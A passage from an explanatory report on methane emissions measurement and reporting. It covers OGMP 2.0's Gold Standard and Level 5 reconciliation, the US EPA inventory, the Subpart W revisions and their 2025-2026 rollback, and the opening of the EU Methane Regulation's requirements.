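A company earns the partnership's "Gold Standard" by bringing its material assets up to the required level on time. It has three years for the assets it operates and five for those it doesn't. For example, a company that joined in 2022 filed its first report in May 2023, had until May 2025 for its operated assets, and has until May 2027 for the rest. Before these deadlines, a company with a credible plan for each asset is on the "Gold Standard Pathway".

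UNEP's documents differ on the required level. Carreras and colleagues describe it as Level 5 for all material assets, but OGMP 2.0's answers to members' questions say that Level 4 is accepted with "demonstrated efforts" to reach Level 5. OGMP 2.0 recommends attempting site-level measurements at about a third of assets, or for a third of emissions, and then making progress each year. A company can therefore hold the Gold Standard before it has reconciled most of its figures.

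A company loses Gold Standard status if it stops reporting, sets no reduction target, departs from its plan or misses the deadlines. It can miss its reduction target and keep the status, because the award concerns only data quality. It also keeps the status if a joint-venture partner refuses to share data or improve its measurements, as long as the company explains what it has done to persuade the partner. A company with large stakes in fields that others operate could therefore hold the Gold Standard while knowing little about much of its emissions.

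### How a company reaches Level 5

The partnership's *Reconciliation and Uncertainty (U&R) in methane emissions estimates for OGMP2.0* (2022) sets out a yearly cycle for reconciliation. A company begins with a Level 4 inventory that includes uncertainty estimates. It then plans which sites to measure, measures them, compares the results with the inventory, and produces a Level 5 estimate. It uses what it learns to plan the next year's measurements.

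A company with a handful of offshore platforms may need to measure all of them often, while one with thousands of wells can measure a sample. Carreras and colleagues explain that the sample must be stratified and unbiased. The company groups sites with similar features, such as design and age, then picks sites at random within each group so that managers can't choose the best-kept ones. OGMP 2.0 sets no minimum sample size, but it warns companies about super-emitters and expects them to justify the distribution of emissions they assume.

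Companies can use sensors on aircraft, drones, boats or trucks, or data from others' measurement campaigns. They must choose technology that has performed well in tests with known releases of gas, or in field comparisons with similar instruments. Satellites alone are enough only at the rare site that always emits more than they can detect. A company can't assume a site emits nothing just because a satellite detected nothing.

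The company then has to turn brief measurements into an annual total, which is difficult where emissions are intermittent. If it keeps detailed operating records, it can match each measurement to what was happening on the site at the time and check whether its inventory predicts the same rate. Otherwise, it needs enough measurements, at enough sites and times, for the average to represent the year. To compare short measurements with longer-term estimates, the 2022 guidance suggests Monte Carlo analysis, in which the company simulates emissions many times with random variations.

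### An example of reconciliation

Suppose a company has 100 similar sites and a Level 4 inventory of 1,000 tonnes of methane a year, or 10 tonnes per site. It measures 20 sites picked at random and finds an average of 15 tonnes a year, with a standard error of 2 tonnes. The standard error is how far the average of such a sample typically falls from the true average. Multiplying by 100 gives an estimate of 1,500 tonnes for all the sites, with a standard error of 200. A 95% margin of error is about twice the standard error, so the company can estimate its emissions at about 1,500 ± 400 tonnes a year.

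The inventory's 1,000 tonnes is below the bottom of this range, so the company must look for sources that it has missed or underestimated. However, the inventory has a margin of error too. If that margin is ±200 tonnes and the errors in the two estimates are independent, the margin for the difference between them is:

√(400² + 200²) ≈ 447 tonnes

The actual difference is 500 tonnes, so chance is unlikely to explain it. If the inventory's margin were ±400 tonnes, the combined margin would be about 566 tonnes, and chance could explain the same difference. A company with a less certain inventory can therefore claim agreement more easily, so reviewers need to see the uncertainty estimates as well as the totals.

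The company sends crews back to the 20 sites, who find that storage tanks account for four of the five extra tonnes per site. After measuring tanks across the asset, the company raises its inventory to 1,400 tonnes. The remaining 100-tonne difference is well within the margin of error. If a company can't trace a discrepancy to any source, Carreras and colleagues suggest that regulators could let it report the difference as "other" until it finds the cause. Reconciliation can also lower a figure, for instance if the inventory used an emission factor that was too high for the company's equipment.

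This procedure can miss super-emitters. If the original inventory were right about 99 of the sites, but an unnoticed failure at the last one added 500 tonnes a year, the true total would again be 1,500 tonnes. A random sample of 20 sites has an 80% chance of missing the faulty one. If it did, the company would measure an average of about 10 tonnes per site, conclude that its inventory was accurate, and report 1,000 tonnes at Level 5. Measuring a different 20 sites each year would find the leak within five years, if it lasted that long.

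### The February 2026 clarification

The 2022 guidance required companies to measure whole sites with different methods from those behind their source-level inventories. But some instruments can survey a whole site and also locate individual leaks, which left it unclear whether a company could use the same technology for both. OGMP 2.0's *Use of Site-level Technology and Acceptable L4 Methods* (2026), which the partnership approved in February, allows this under five conditions:

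- The technology has public evidence of its performance, such as a regulator's approval or peer-reviewed tests.
- It can detect sufficiently small emissions and trace them to individual sources.
- The company uses the emissions it finds to update its source-level inventory.
- The inventory takes account of important intermittent releases, such as liquids unloading.
- The company uses independent datasets for its source-level and site-level estimates.

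The last condition prevents a company from building an inventory from one flight and then using the same flight to confirm it. Separate datasets are still a weaker safeguard than separate methods. If an instrument reads 20% too low, it will probably do so on both flights, and the two estimates will match even though both are too low. Public performance tests reduce this risk but don't remove it. The partnership acknowledges that no site-level technology can identify every source in every case, so it expects companies to combine several methods at Level 4.

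The clarification also allows a "measurement-based" Level 4 report to cover equipment that nobody has measured. A company may use a manufacturer's emission rates if they suit its operating conditions and it has procedures for identifying abnormal events. It may also use emission factors from field studies, other members or regulations if they come from measurements of comparable equipment.

An asset reaches Level 5 if site-level measurements confirm the inventory, or if they reveal a discrepancy and the company learns enough from investigating it to produce a better estimate. After finding a discrepancy, the company can claim Level 5 with a plan to correct the inventory the following year. This gives companies time to follow up, but a report can reach the top level while its source-level figures are still wrong.

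### How much production has reached Level 5

By October 2026, OGMP 2.0 had 163 member companies, which operated in 90 countries and produced 43% of the world's oil and gas. Coverage had barely changed since March, when OGMP 2.0 (2026) reported nearly 160 companies and gave their share as "around 45 per cent" in the text and 43% in its table.

Much less production has reached the highest level. In 2024, the 238 assets at Level 5 supplied 7% of the world's oil and gas. The March analysis forecasts how this share will grow if membership stays the same and companies follow their plans:

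| Country | Level 5 share of production, 2024 | Forecast for 2027 | Forecast for 2030 | Members' share of production, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 32% | 81% | 81% | 99% |
| United States | 13% | 38% | 42% | 50% |
| Australia | 10% | 42% | 42% | 93% |
| Brazil | 1% | 91% | 92% | 92% |
| Qatar | 0% | 68% | 94% | 97% |
| Turkmenistan | 0% | 1% | 1% | 9% |
| Saudi Arabia | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
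| World | 7% | 26% | 28% | 43% |

The 2030 figure is about 30% in the analysis's text and one-third in its title. Almost all of the growth is expected by 2027, so the reports for that year will be a good test of the forecast. Brazil and Qatar would have to go from almost none to most of their production within three years.

Australia seems to be moving quickly. The Queenslander's *Gas industry urged to pull 'emergency brake' on warming* (2026), an account of the partnership's October report, reports that 21% of Australian production meets the highest reporting standard, twice the March figure for 2024. It gives a forecast of 61% for 2027, up from 42%.

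According to OGN News, UNEP's 2025 results showed that 65 companies with 17% of world production had achieved the Gold Standard and another 50, with 15%, were on the pathway to it. A further 22 companies reported data but did not meet the requirements. The 17% is more than double the share of production at Level 5 in 2024, partly because small assets are exempt and non-operated assets have later deadlines, but also because companies can qualify with Level 4 data. Since a supplier can hold the Gold Standard without reconciled figures at every site, a buyer who wants gas from sites that have them would need to ask about the particular asset.

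### Whether reported emissions rose

Generic emission factors often miss large leaks, so a company's reported emissions should generally rise when it starts measuring. Carreras and colleagues tell regulators to expect this and to give companies time before holding them to a limit on methane intensity, the amount of methane emitted per unit of fuel. EDF, which is not an independent observer because it sits on the partnership's Steering Group, similarly advises investors to expect higher figures during the transition and to treat them as a sign of better data rather than worse performance.

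However, the assets that had reached Level 5 in 2024 reported emitting only about 500,000 tonnes of methane, equivalent to around 0.1% of the energy they produced. According to the March analysis, this is 10 to 20 times lower than estimates of the global average. The 0.1% is a share of the energy in both oil and gas, so it isn't directly comparable with the loss rates in the American surveys, which are shares of gas alone.

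These findings are compatible if companies took their cleanest assets to Level 5 first, or if they fixed leaks they found while getting there. To separate the effect of measurement from those explanations, researchers would need to follow the same assets from Level 3 to Level 5 and know what repairs the companies had made. Outsiders can't do this because most asset-level figures are confidential.

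The members' combined total is harder to explain. The Queenslander puts it at about 2.5 million tonnes of methane, while the IEA's estimate for the world's oil and gas operations is 81 million. If members emitted methane at the industry's average rate, their 43% of production would account for about 35 million tonnes, or 14 times what they reported. If the members' figure and the IEA's were both right, other companies would have to emit about 24 times as much methane per unit of production as members do.

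Part of this difference is probably real. Members include many large companies with modern facilities, and the MethaneAIR flights found that American basins with many old, low-producing wells had some of the highest loss rates. The comparison is also rough, because companies report only their own share of an asset's emissions and the 43% includes assets that have not reported yet. But better management and incomplete reporting seem unlikely to fully explain a factor of 24. Under-reporting probably explains some of it, especially since 31% of the reported emissions do not come from measurement-based data.

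The field studies in the previous section don't settle the question, because researchers compared their measurements with government inventories or regulatory filings, not with OGMP 2.0 reports. An outside team that flies over a member's site to measure its emissions usually has no published figure for that site to compare with its results.

### The limits of a voluntary scheme

Companies that produce more than half of the world's oil and gas have not joined OGMP 2.0, and the March analysis found no production by members in Saudi Arabia, Iran or Kuwait. Operators with the worst emissions have the least reason to volunteer. Members face no fine for poor reporting; the only penalty is losing the Gold Standard.

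Supporters can reply that a voluntary scheme let companies and regulators develop workable methods before governments made them compulsory, as the EU has since done. Companies with voluntary commitments to near-zero emissions also now account for more than half of world production, up from less than 20% in 2021, according to IEA's *No sign that global energy-related methane emissions fell in 2025*. But as the title indicates, the commitments have not yet produced a visible fall in emissions.

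Better data can show a company where to act. The October report describes a facility where the Australian producer Woodside traced 70% of methane emissions to three turbines. Changing the guidance on their minimum load could cut emissions by 700 tonnes a year. A single site-level figure would not have identified the turbines, which is a good reason to require source-level data as well.

### Who chooses the methods and checks the results

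Critics can also object that each company picks its own instruments, sample size and measurement dates, and could therefore choose ones that produce low figures. Carreras and colleagues defend this flexibility, arguing that operations differ greatly and technology keeps improving. For example, a sampling plan designed for thousands of wells would make little sense for three offshore platforms.

UNEP staff review each company's plans and data, but they need enough detail to do so. The Oil and Gas Climate Initiative (OGCI), a group led by oil company chief executives, publishes *Documentation for OGMP 2.0 level 4 and level 5 methods*, which lists the information companies should supply. According to the document, companies had mostly described their methods in theory, and UNEP would need "a consistent basis" for evaluating them in practice.

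The consensus rule may make these requirements hard to tighten, because a single company could block a change. It also lets UNEP, the European Commission and the environmental groups stop companies from weakening them.

The public sees only part of what companies submit. UNEP publishes each company's target and its emissions by reporting level and main source, with separate totals for operated and non-operated assets. Companies can comment on this information before publication. OGMP 2.0 withholds figures for individual assets and countries unless the company consents, citing competition law. Carreras and colleagues suggest that governments could require more openness in their own rules and remove the coordinates of sensitive sites.

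Satellite alerts make some information public anyway. Through its Methane Alert and Response System, UNEP notifies governments and companies of large plumes and publishes the non-proprietary data after 45 to 75 days. It has sent more than 3,500 alerts to 33 countries, according to OGN News. These alerts help outsiders find a large leak that a company has ignored, but not check the company's annual emissions total, because satellites miss most smaller sources.

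IMEO checks Level 5 reports, which don't need approval from an outside auditor. Staff first look for missing assets, inconsistent units and other errors, partly by comparing a company's list of assets with external databases. They then look for unusual trends and for assets whose emissions differ greatly from those of similar ones. They also compare the reports with satellite data and scientific studies, and may commission new measurements of a particular asset. Finally, they review the company's choice of technology and its explanation of any discrepancies.

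IMEO is more independent than an auditor that the company pays, because governments and foundations fund it and members pay no fee. But UNEP also recruits members and presents the partnership's growth as an achievement, so it has a reason to avoid driving companies away. UNEP decided that 22 companies had not met the requirements, which is some evidence that it applies the rules anyway.

Companies that need an external certificate for a regulator or a buyer can hire a commercial auditor and show the auditor the assurance document that OGMP 2.0 issues for each Level 5 asset. OGMP 2.0 published guidance on Level 5 verification in November 2026. An auditor who only reviews documents can confirm that a company followed the procedure, but not that its sample included the sites that were leaking, for example through an open hatch. Measuring a random selection of Level 5 sites without notice would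 be a much stronger test, particularly if UNEP published the results beside the companies' own figures.

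## How the United States revised its methane reporting, then moved to undo it

UNEP can take away a company's Gold Standard, but it can't force the company to report. The US government can, and since 2010 it has required large oil and gas facilities to file annual figures under Subpart W. It also compiles a national inventory that covers the whole industry. The EPA drew on field studies when it updated the inventory in stages from 2016 and rewrote Subpart W in 2024. Since 2025 it has been trying to stop collecting most of the data.

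### Corrections to the national inventory

The EPA published a new edition of the inventory every April from 2013 to 2024. Each edition covers every year since 1990, so when the agency changes a method it usually recalculates the old totals too.

A large correction in April 2016 concerned gathering stations, which compress and dry the gas from many wells before it goes to a processing plant or a long-distance pipeline. A memo, EPA's *Inventory of U.S. GHG Emissions and Sinks 1990-2014* (2016), explains how the agency had estimated their emissions until then. Federal records covering 86,000 miles of gathering pipeline showed three stations with five or more compressors. The 1996 study by the EPA and the Gas Research Institute scaled this up to the country's 340,000 miles:

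3 × (340,000 ÷ 86,000) ≈ 12 stations

The three stations averaged eight compressors each, so the national estimate of 12 stations gave a total of 96 compressors. The EPA later divided the 12 stations among six regions and rounded the number in each region to a whole number, which left 10 stations and 80 compressors. For other years, it scaled the count by pipeline mileage, which it estimated from the number of active gas wells. The emission factors came from compressors on long-distance pipelines because the study had not tested large compressors at gathering stations. The station counts covered only the biggest stations. The EPA counted much of the equipment at smaller stations with equipment at well sites.

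Researchers then measured 114 gathering stations and used state permits and company data to scale up the results. They estimated that 4,549 stations emitted 1.697 million tonnes of methane in 2012. The old method gave 226,000 tonnes for the same kinds of source, less than a seventh as much. In *Methane research provides key data for new EPA greenhouse gas inventory* (2016), one of the researchers, Marchese, said the EPA's use of the results had added nearly 1.5 million tonnes a year to the inventory. That was more than a fifth of the inventory's methane total for natural gas operations.

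The EPA turned the measurements into a new emission factor. Dividing the national total by the number of stations gives about 373 tonnes per station a year. The agency applied a single per-station factor to every year since 1990 and estimated the number of stations from gas production. If companies had replaced leaky equipment over those decades, the inventory would not show it. The EPA recognised this and said it might reconsider.

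The same research found that processing plants emitted 40% less than the inventory had estimated. But according to EPA (2017), most of the emission factors for processing in the 2016 edition still came from the 1996 study, and the agency was only then considering replacements. The EPA therefore adopted a large upward correction before a smaller downward one, which is some evidence that it was not trying to keep the total low.

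For the 2018 edition, EPA (2018) also reconsidered its estimates of equipment per well after someone outside the agency noticed inconsistent well counts in companies' filings. According to the American Gas Association (2023), the trade body for gas utilities, in 2022 EPA began counting gas that escapes beyond the customer's meter, such as from household appliances, and calculated these emissions for earlier years too. By the 2023 edition, EPA's *Natural Gas and Petroleum Systems in the GHG Inventory* (2023) included figures for individual basins as well as for the whole country.

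### Why a large gap remained

The EPA inventory's total stayed well below what aircraft and ground teams were finding. In *EPA inventory shows U.S. oil & gas methane emissions remain a major problem*, Lyon (2018) reported that the draft 2018 edition put oil and gas methane emissions at 8.1 million tonnes for 2016, 1% less than in 2015 and 3% more than in 2005. Alvarez and colleagues estimated 13 million tonnes for 2015.

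One reason is that the EPA used different kinds of evidence for different parts of the industry. For gathering stations it used measurements of whole sites, and its 2015 figure was close to Alvarez and colleagues'. For production sites it drew partly on companies' Subpart W filings, and its figure was less than half theirs. Most of those filings contained emissions that were calculated rather than measured, so faults that companies left out were also missing from the inventory. The close match for gathering is weaker evidence than it looks, because Alvarez and colleagues probably relied on many of the same station measurements as the EPA.

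Even the new gathering factor was incomplete. The researchers excluded emissions they identified as non-routine, such as gas vented to empty equipment before maintenance. They also missed most of the unburnt gas in engine exhaust, which leaves through tall stacks and can pass above instruments on the ground. The EPA estimated these sources separately, with its existing methods.

The industry could still cite the inventory as evidence of low losses. The American Gas Association (2024) used the 2024 edition to calculate that methane emissions from natural gas systems equalled 0.81% of the gas withdrawn from wells. The MethaneAIR flights found losses of 1.6% in major production areas. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the inventory reports oil systems separately and the flights did not cover the pipes that deliver gas to cities. But field measurements had repeatedly contradicted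 the kind of calculation that produced the lower figure.

### The charge on excess methane

In August 2022, Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, a large climate and tax law that required the EPA to revise Subpart W within two years. Under the revised rule, reports had to use empirical data and accurately reflect each facility's total emissions, and companies had to be allowed to submit their own measurements. EDF (2022) urged the agency that October to carry out this instruction.

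The act also created a Waste Emissions Charge on methane above a set threshold. The charge applied to facilities that reported more than 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year and was based on their Subpart W figures. The rate was $900 a tonne for 2024 emissions, rising to $1,500 from 2026. Alongside the charge, the law provided companies with $1.36 billion in financial and technical assistance, according to EPA's *Rulemakings, Policy, and Laws to Address Methane Emissions*.

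For a production facility that sells gas, the threshold was 0.2% of the gas it sold:

Charge = (reported methane − threshold) × rate per tonne

Suppose a facility sells 10 billion cubic feet of gas a year. Its threshold is 20 million cubic feet, or about 384 tonnes of methane. If it reports 1,000 tonnes, it pays $924,000 at the full rate for the 616 tonnes above the threshold. If better measurement raises its reported emissions to 2,000 tonnes, it pays $2.42 million, or 2.6 times as much, even though its actual emissions haven't changed.

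A charge gives companies a good reason to fix leaks, but it also makes accurate reporting more expensive for companies that have been underestimating their emissions. Before 2022, a company that reported higher emissions mainly risked its reputation.

### The May 2024 reporting rule

The EPA issued the revised Subpart W on 6 May 2024, and most of the changes applied to emissions from 2025 onwards. The agency used newer field studies to update the standard factors, including those for pneumatic controllers in the earlier example. A company could therefore still meet the law's requirement for empirical data by multiplying equipment counts by averages, as long as the averages came from measurements.

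The rule also changed how operators account for emissions from flares and engines, which older methods had handled badly. Operators can now assume that a flare destroys the usual 98% of its methane only if they monitor it closely; otherwise they must assume 95% or 92%. A flare at 92% releases four times as much methane as one at 98%. Operators must also account for unburnt methane in engine exhaust, which the gathering study had largely missed.

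The rule created a new category for large releases that the other methods don't cover, such as a well blowout. Companies must report an event if its methane emissions reach 100 kg an hour. A release at that rate for 30 days would add 72 tonnes, nearly six times the annual total of the invented gas site. But this category can't close the whole gap, because most US onshore emissions probably come from sources below the threshold.

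Companies can measure emissions from some sources, including controllers and leaks, instead of using the standard factors. This makes individual reports more accurate, but letting companies choose can bias the total. Suppose two sites would each report 10 tonnes under the standard factors, but one emits 5 tonnes and the other 15. The cleaner site's operator has a reason to measure and report 5, while the other operator has a reason to keep the factors and report 10. The reported total would then be 15 tonnes instead of the true 20, which the factors alone would have given. A regulator can avoid this by requiring everyone to measure, or by raising the factors for those who don't.

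The rule did not require companies to reconcile their figures with whole-site measurements, which OGMP 2.0 requires at Level 5. In August 2024 the EPA asked for information on how Subpart W could use advanced measurement technology. According to the EPA's *Methane Emissions Reduction Program and GHGRP Subpart W*, the comment period closed on 27 November, about eight weeks before the change of administration.

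### Detections by outside observers

The EPA also created the Super Emitter Program, which lets certified third parties use approved remote-sensing technology, such as satellites, to look for releases of at least 100 kg an hour and report them to the agency. The EPA then notifies the operator. The programme is part of the 2024 emission standards, which limit pollution, but it also affects reporting because an operator that confirms a large release after a notification may have to include it in its Subpart W total.

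This arrangement addresses the main weakness of an equipment count, since an observer can detect an open tank hatch that the operator hasn't noticed. A company also no longer fully controls the evidence about its own emissions.

Operators objected that a notification could expose them to lawsuits. The American Exploration & Production Council (AXPC), which represents independent drillers, told the EPA in May 2024 that the programme served "an important function" but should not trigger mandatory repairs or reports. A year later, under the new administration, AXPC called the programme a "significant strain on resources" with "seemingly no transparency" and recommended removing it from all requirements. If the EPA kept the programme, AXPC wanted it to resemble Natural Gas STAR, a voluntary EPA programme.

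The concern about evidence has some basis. Zimmerle and colleagues found in Colorado that some of the plumes aircraft detect come from maintenance that operators already know about. A third party that sees one of these plumes can't tell from the image whether anything has gone wrong. This is a stronger reason to let operators explain detections than to stop collecting them.

### How much reported emissions rose

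Companies expected the new methods to raise their figures. In August 2026, the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University that collects government records, published an investigation with the environmental news site DeSmog (National Security Archive, 2026). The investigation quotes an energy analyst who told a private trade group meeting in 2023 that the revised rule would be a "major PR headache" because companies would have to explain to investors why previously unreported emissions were appearing.

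One consultant predicted in 2025 that some companies' reported methane emissions would rise four- to tenfold. Another told a gas industry conference in spring 2026 that the new requirements would raise reported emissions by roughly 16%. They could both be right if the largest increases are limited to companies that together report a small share of emissions. If companies with 5% of reported emissions saw their figures quadruple and everyone else's stayed the same, the industry's total would rise by 15%. If the increase were tenfold, companies with less than 2% of emissions would have the same effect.

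A 16% increase in the national total would close only part of the gap found in the field studies, which estimated onshore emissions at roughly 1.4 to 1.8 times the official figure. This comparison is rough because the inventory includes small operations that don't report under Subpart W.

There is much less evidence of what happened. In July 2026 EQT, a major American gas producer, cited the revised rule as one reason its reported methane emissions rose in 2025. This isn't enough to judge either forecast, because EQT is only one company and it gave other reasons too. A proper test would compare all companies' reports before and after the change, preferably with the 2025 emissions calculated by both methods. The EPA has twice postponed the deadline for the first reports needed for this comparison.

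### From repealing the charge to suspending reports

The reversal began with the charge and then extended to the reports themselves. Several of the later steps are still proposals:

| Date | Action | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2025 | President Trump signs a resolution against the regulation for the methane charge | In force |
| 4 July 2025 | A new law postpones the charge to emissions in 2034 and later | In force |
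| 16 September 2025 | The EPA publishes a proposal to end or suspend most greenhouse gas reporting | Not final by 13 October 2026 |
| 27 February 2026 | The EPA moves the deadline for 2025 reports from 31 March to 30 October 2026 | Replaced by a later deadline |
| 8 October 2026 | The EPA moves the same deadline to 10 March 2027 | In force |
| 27 October 2026 | The EPA announces looser methane emission standards | Proposed |

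The March 2025 resolution cancelled the regulation that explained how companies would calculate and pay the charge, but the charge remained in the Inflation Reduction Act. In May the EPA removed the related reporting requirements from its regulations. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax and spending law, then postponed the charge by ten years (EPA, 2026), so companies will owe nothing on their emissions before 2034.

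The American Petroleum Institute (API), the main oil and gas trade association, had begun supporting federal methane regulation in 2021. According to Truthout's *Trump Is Rolling Back Methane Reporting Rules. Can Nonprofits Fill the Gap?*, API welcomed the end of the methane charge regulation, calling the charge a "punitive tax on American energy production".

The September 2025 proposal covers the entire Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, which also collects data from power plants, steel mills and other large emitters. The program grew out of a 2008 spending law in which Congress gave the EPA $3.5 million to write a mandatory reporting rule, according to Mondaq, a legal news service. The EPA proposes to end reporting for 46 of the program's 47 source categories. Within Subpart W, which covers ten segments of the oil and gas industry, reporting would end for local gas distribution. For the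 other nine segments, including production, processing and storage, it would pause until 2034.

The EPA treats oil and gas differently because Congress required methane reporting from the industry in 2022 (Chemnick, 2026, *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement*). The agency can't repeal a duty that Congress imposed, so it proposed suspending it until the year the methane charge begins. Attorneys general from 23 states supported this approach in a joint letter (State Attorneys General, 2025). A court might not accept it, because the July 2025 law changed the start date of the charge but left in place the separate instruction that Subpart W reports be accurate and use empirical data.

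The EPA argues that the reporting programme has no material effect on its core work and estimates that the proposal would save companies $303 million a year. That averages around $37,000 for each of about 8,200 reporters, although the actual cost varies greatly between a single power plant and an operator with thousands of wells.

### Deadlines that kept moving

When the EPA first postponed the 2025 reports, it expected to decide the programme's future before the new October deadline. In August 2026, the National Security Archive still expected a final rule "any day". On 13 October, *EPA Regulatory Plan Signals Emissions Shift* (Jones, 2026) described the proposal as pending.

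By then the EPA had postponed the reports again, this time through an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. The agency said it needed more time to consider comments on the September 2025 proposal, and that companies should be able to benefit from any changes it makes for the 2025 reporting year. It could therefore still change the requirements for emissions that have already occurred. If it does so before 10 March 2027, the public may never see a full year of data collected under the 2024 rule.

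Despite the delay, companies still have to submit their 2025 figures unless the EPA finalises a change. But they must decide whether to pay for new measurements and software without knowing which rules will apply. The Independent Petroleum Association of America (IPAA), which represents many small producers, complained about this uncertainty in a letter to the agency (IPAA, 2026).

The EPA also missed its scheduled April 2025 publication of the latest national inventory. Truthout reports that the agency published no inventory that year, for the first time in nearly three decades. Staff had still produced one, since EDF's online library holds the energy chapter of the EPA's *Inventory of U.S. Greenhouse Gas Emissions and Sinks* for 1990 to 2023.

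### The separate proposal on emission standards

The rules on how much methane companies may release are separate from the rules on reporting it. The EPA could suspend Subpart W and leave the emission standards alone, or weaken the standards and keep collecting reports. In October 2026 it proposed changes to the standards, while its proposal on reporting was still unresolved.

EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the 2024 standards as unworkable and puts their cost at $18 billion. The new proposal would set requirements for well sites based either on how much they produce or on whether they are conventional. It would also let operators flare the gas that comes up with oil if the equipment destroys 95% of it, rather than requiring them to send all of it to a sales pipeline. The agency expects more oil and gas production and $45 billion in savings, none of which come from the change to greenhouse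 gas reporting.

The proposal would also abolish the Super Emitter Program. The EPA cites legal concerns and says operators already have other ways to get timely information about large emissions. Operators are increasingly using aircraft, satellites and sensors. However, a company that pays for its own survey can decide when to fly and whether to publish the results, whereas the programme let outsiders report large emissions without relying on the company.

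The EPA held public hearings on 16 and 17 November and extended the comment period by two days, to 18 December 2026, according to Inquisitr's *EPA adds 2 days to comment window on methane emissions proposal* (2026).

### What the industry asked for

Most of the large oil and gas companies and trade groups that commented, including API, the American Gas Association, AXPC, ExxonMobil and Shell, asked the EPA to keep the reporting programme. API argued that the programme's benefits outweighed its costs, particularly if the agency adopted the changes API proposed to Subpart W. Companies use the data to show investors that their emissions have fallen and to support claims for tax credits on carbon capture, hydrogen and biofuels. In October 2025, API's president, Mike Sommers, said "We want to continue to report" and that companies preferred stricter rules to a decade or more of uncertainty.

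In a private January 2025 letter to the incoming administration, obtained by the National Security Archive, American Gas Association lawyer Timothy Parr similarly wrote that the association relied on the EPA's data to show that gas utilities had reduced methane emissions. He also asked the EPA to let companies rely more on their own emission factors and on advanced methane measurement in their Subpart W reports.

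The archive interprets that request as an attempt to get looser rules, but it could also lead to better data, since OGMP 2.0 asks for company-specific information at Level 4. Reports would probably become more accurate if companies had to use representative samples and accept the results. If companies could instead choose whichever method gave the lower figure, reported emissions would fall for the reason in the two-site example.

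Smaller producers had a different complaint. IPAA told the EPA that the 2024 calculations were so complex that thousands of companies would face significant costs "just to confirm they fall below reporting thresholds". The objection has some merit, because a producer may have to add up emissions from all its wells in a basin to find out whether it reaches 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. That is roughly 890 tonnes of methane, or the emissions of 70 sites like the invented one. IPAA also says methane rules threaten to make its members' low-producing wells unviable.

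Those wells supply around 6% of US oil and gas but emit roughly half of the industry's methane, according to studies cited by the National Security Archive. Measuring each well would be expensive relative to the fuel it produces, but exempting them would leave a large part of the emissions out of the data. Regional flights or a random sample could estimate their combined emissions more cheaply, although neither would show each owner's share.

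A few producers did want to end the programme. Continental Resources, oil billionaire Harold Hamm's company, asked the EPA to eliminate it, and the Ohio Oil and Gas Association wanted reporting to become voluntary. Manufacturers were more divided. The National Association of Manufacturers had asked for the first delay to the 2025 reports, but it warns in *EPA Pushes Back GHG Reporting Deadline as It Contemplates the Program's Future* that full repeal would remove a reliable and cost-effective way to report.

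Public records show that API met EPA staff in March 2025, shortly before the agency announced it would reconsider Subpart W, and at least three more times that year. AXPC and IPAA also held meetings. The meetings show that the trade groups had access, and the documents set out what they wanted, but neither establishes that lobbying produced the September proposal. The proposal goes further than most of the groups asked, since the companies wanted a federal programme with easier methods and the EPA proposed to suspend the programme for most of them.

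### The case for keeping the reports

Edwin LaMair, a lawyer at EDF, defends the programme on the grounds that every facility has to follow the same enforceable rules, so outsiders can compare companies and track them over time even while experts disagree about particular methods. This defence is reasonable even though the reported figures may be too low. An unchanged method can still show some changes in a company's equipment, and researchers need published figures to compare with their own measurements.

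EPA staff made some of the same arguments internally. In a briefing that probably dates from early 2025, they warned that if the federal data stopped, independent groups might publish their own inventories without "the same level of transparency, peer review, stakeholder inclusion, or documentation". They noted that states from Iowa to North Carolina used federal data in their own inventories, and said that separate state systems would cause gaps and double-counting. They also credited the federal inventory with helping the United States press China, India and Brazil to disclose their emissions.

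Exporters might also need the data, because European methane rules will require verified figures on imported fuel. Romito argues in *Why Capital Markets Still Demand Methane Data Despite EPA Rollbacks* that insurers and investors may assume the worst about a company that can't document its emissions. Romito works for a consultancy that advises energy companies, so the argument is partly a sales pitch, but the industry's defence of the programme supports it.

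Other organisations are preparing to replace some of the federal data. The University of Texas at Austin is developing a voluntary system called Open GHGRP. Climate TRACE, a non-profit coalition, uses satellites and other remote sensing to estimate emissions from individual facilities. Some producers pay private firms to certify their gas as low in methane. Environmental groups reported that monitors from one such firm, Project Canary, regularly missed pollution at sites in Colorado because of where they were placed and how often they were offline. The firm replied that it was not certifying those sites.

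Voluntary systems will probably also miss many of the largest producers. Truthout cites a database, compiled by two environmental groups, in which more than half of the 100 largest onshore producers have no public commitment to reduce methane. Texas emits more greenhouse gases than any other state and has no reporting requirement of its own, yet its attorney general signed the letter supporting the federal suspension.

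## What the EU Methane Regulation makes operators measure

While the EPA was preparing to suspend its reports, companies in the EU were filing their first ones under a new law. *Regulation (EU) 2024/1787 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the EU Methane Regulation, took effect on 4 August 2024. It makes much of OGMP 2.0's voluntary framework legally binding, including the comparison with whole-site measurements that the EPA left out of Subpart W. The European Parliament passed the law by 530 votes to 63, and every government except Hungary's supported it (Piria, 2025, *Penalty regimes for violations of the EU Methane Regulation*).

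The regulation covers wells, processing plants, pipelines, gas storage, LNG terminals and coal mines. It includes wells that no longer produce, but not oil refineries or customers' gas meters. Fuel imports, which supply 97% of the EU's oil and 90% of its gas, come under separate rules.

### The evidence behind the law

In the regulation's recitals, which set out the reasons for it, EU lawmakers wrote that national figures often rely on default emission factors instead of source-level measurements, which leaves the origin, frequency and size of emissions uncertain. Several member states still used Tier 1, the IPCC's crudest method, for coal, oil and gas. Many countries that export fuel to the EU had not submitted full inventories to the UN.

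This is evidence of poor data, which is weaker than evidence of underreporting. The recitals cite no aircraft or satellite survey and don't estimate how inaccurate Europe's totals might be. The only finding they take from the impact assessment by the European Commission, the EU's executive, is that the EU could cost-effectively eliminate 77% of the methane that oil, gas and coal would otherwise emit in 2030.

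Lawmakers also used the inventories they had criticised, which attribute more than half of the energy sector's direct methane emissions to unintentional releases. If the emission factors used in those inventories are unreliable, this estimate is too.

### Three steps from factors to site measurements

As in OGMP 2.0, the deadlines are later for non-operated assets, which a company partly owns but does not run.

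Operators had to report emissions from every source by 5 August 2025, but they could use generic emission factors to estimate all of them. The regulation defines these as standard factors that come from inventories or databases and have not been verified by direct measurement. The invented gas site's figure of 12.7 tonnes would have been acceptable in this first report.

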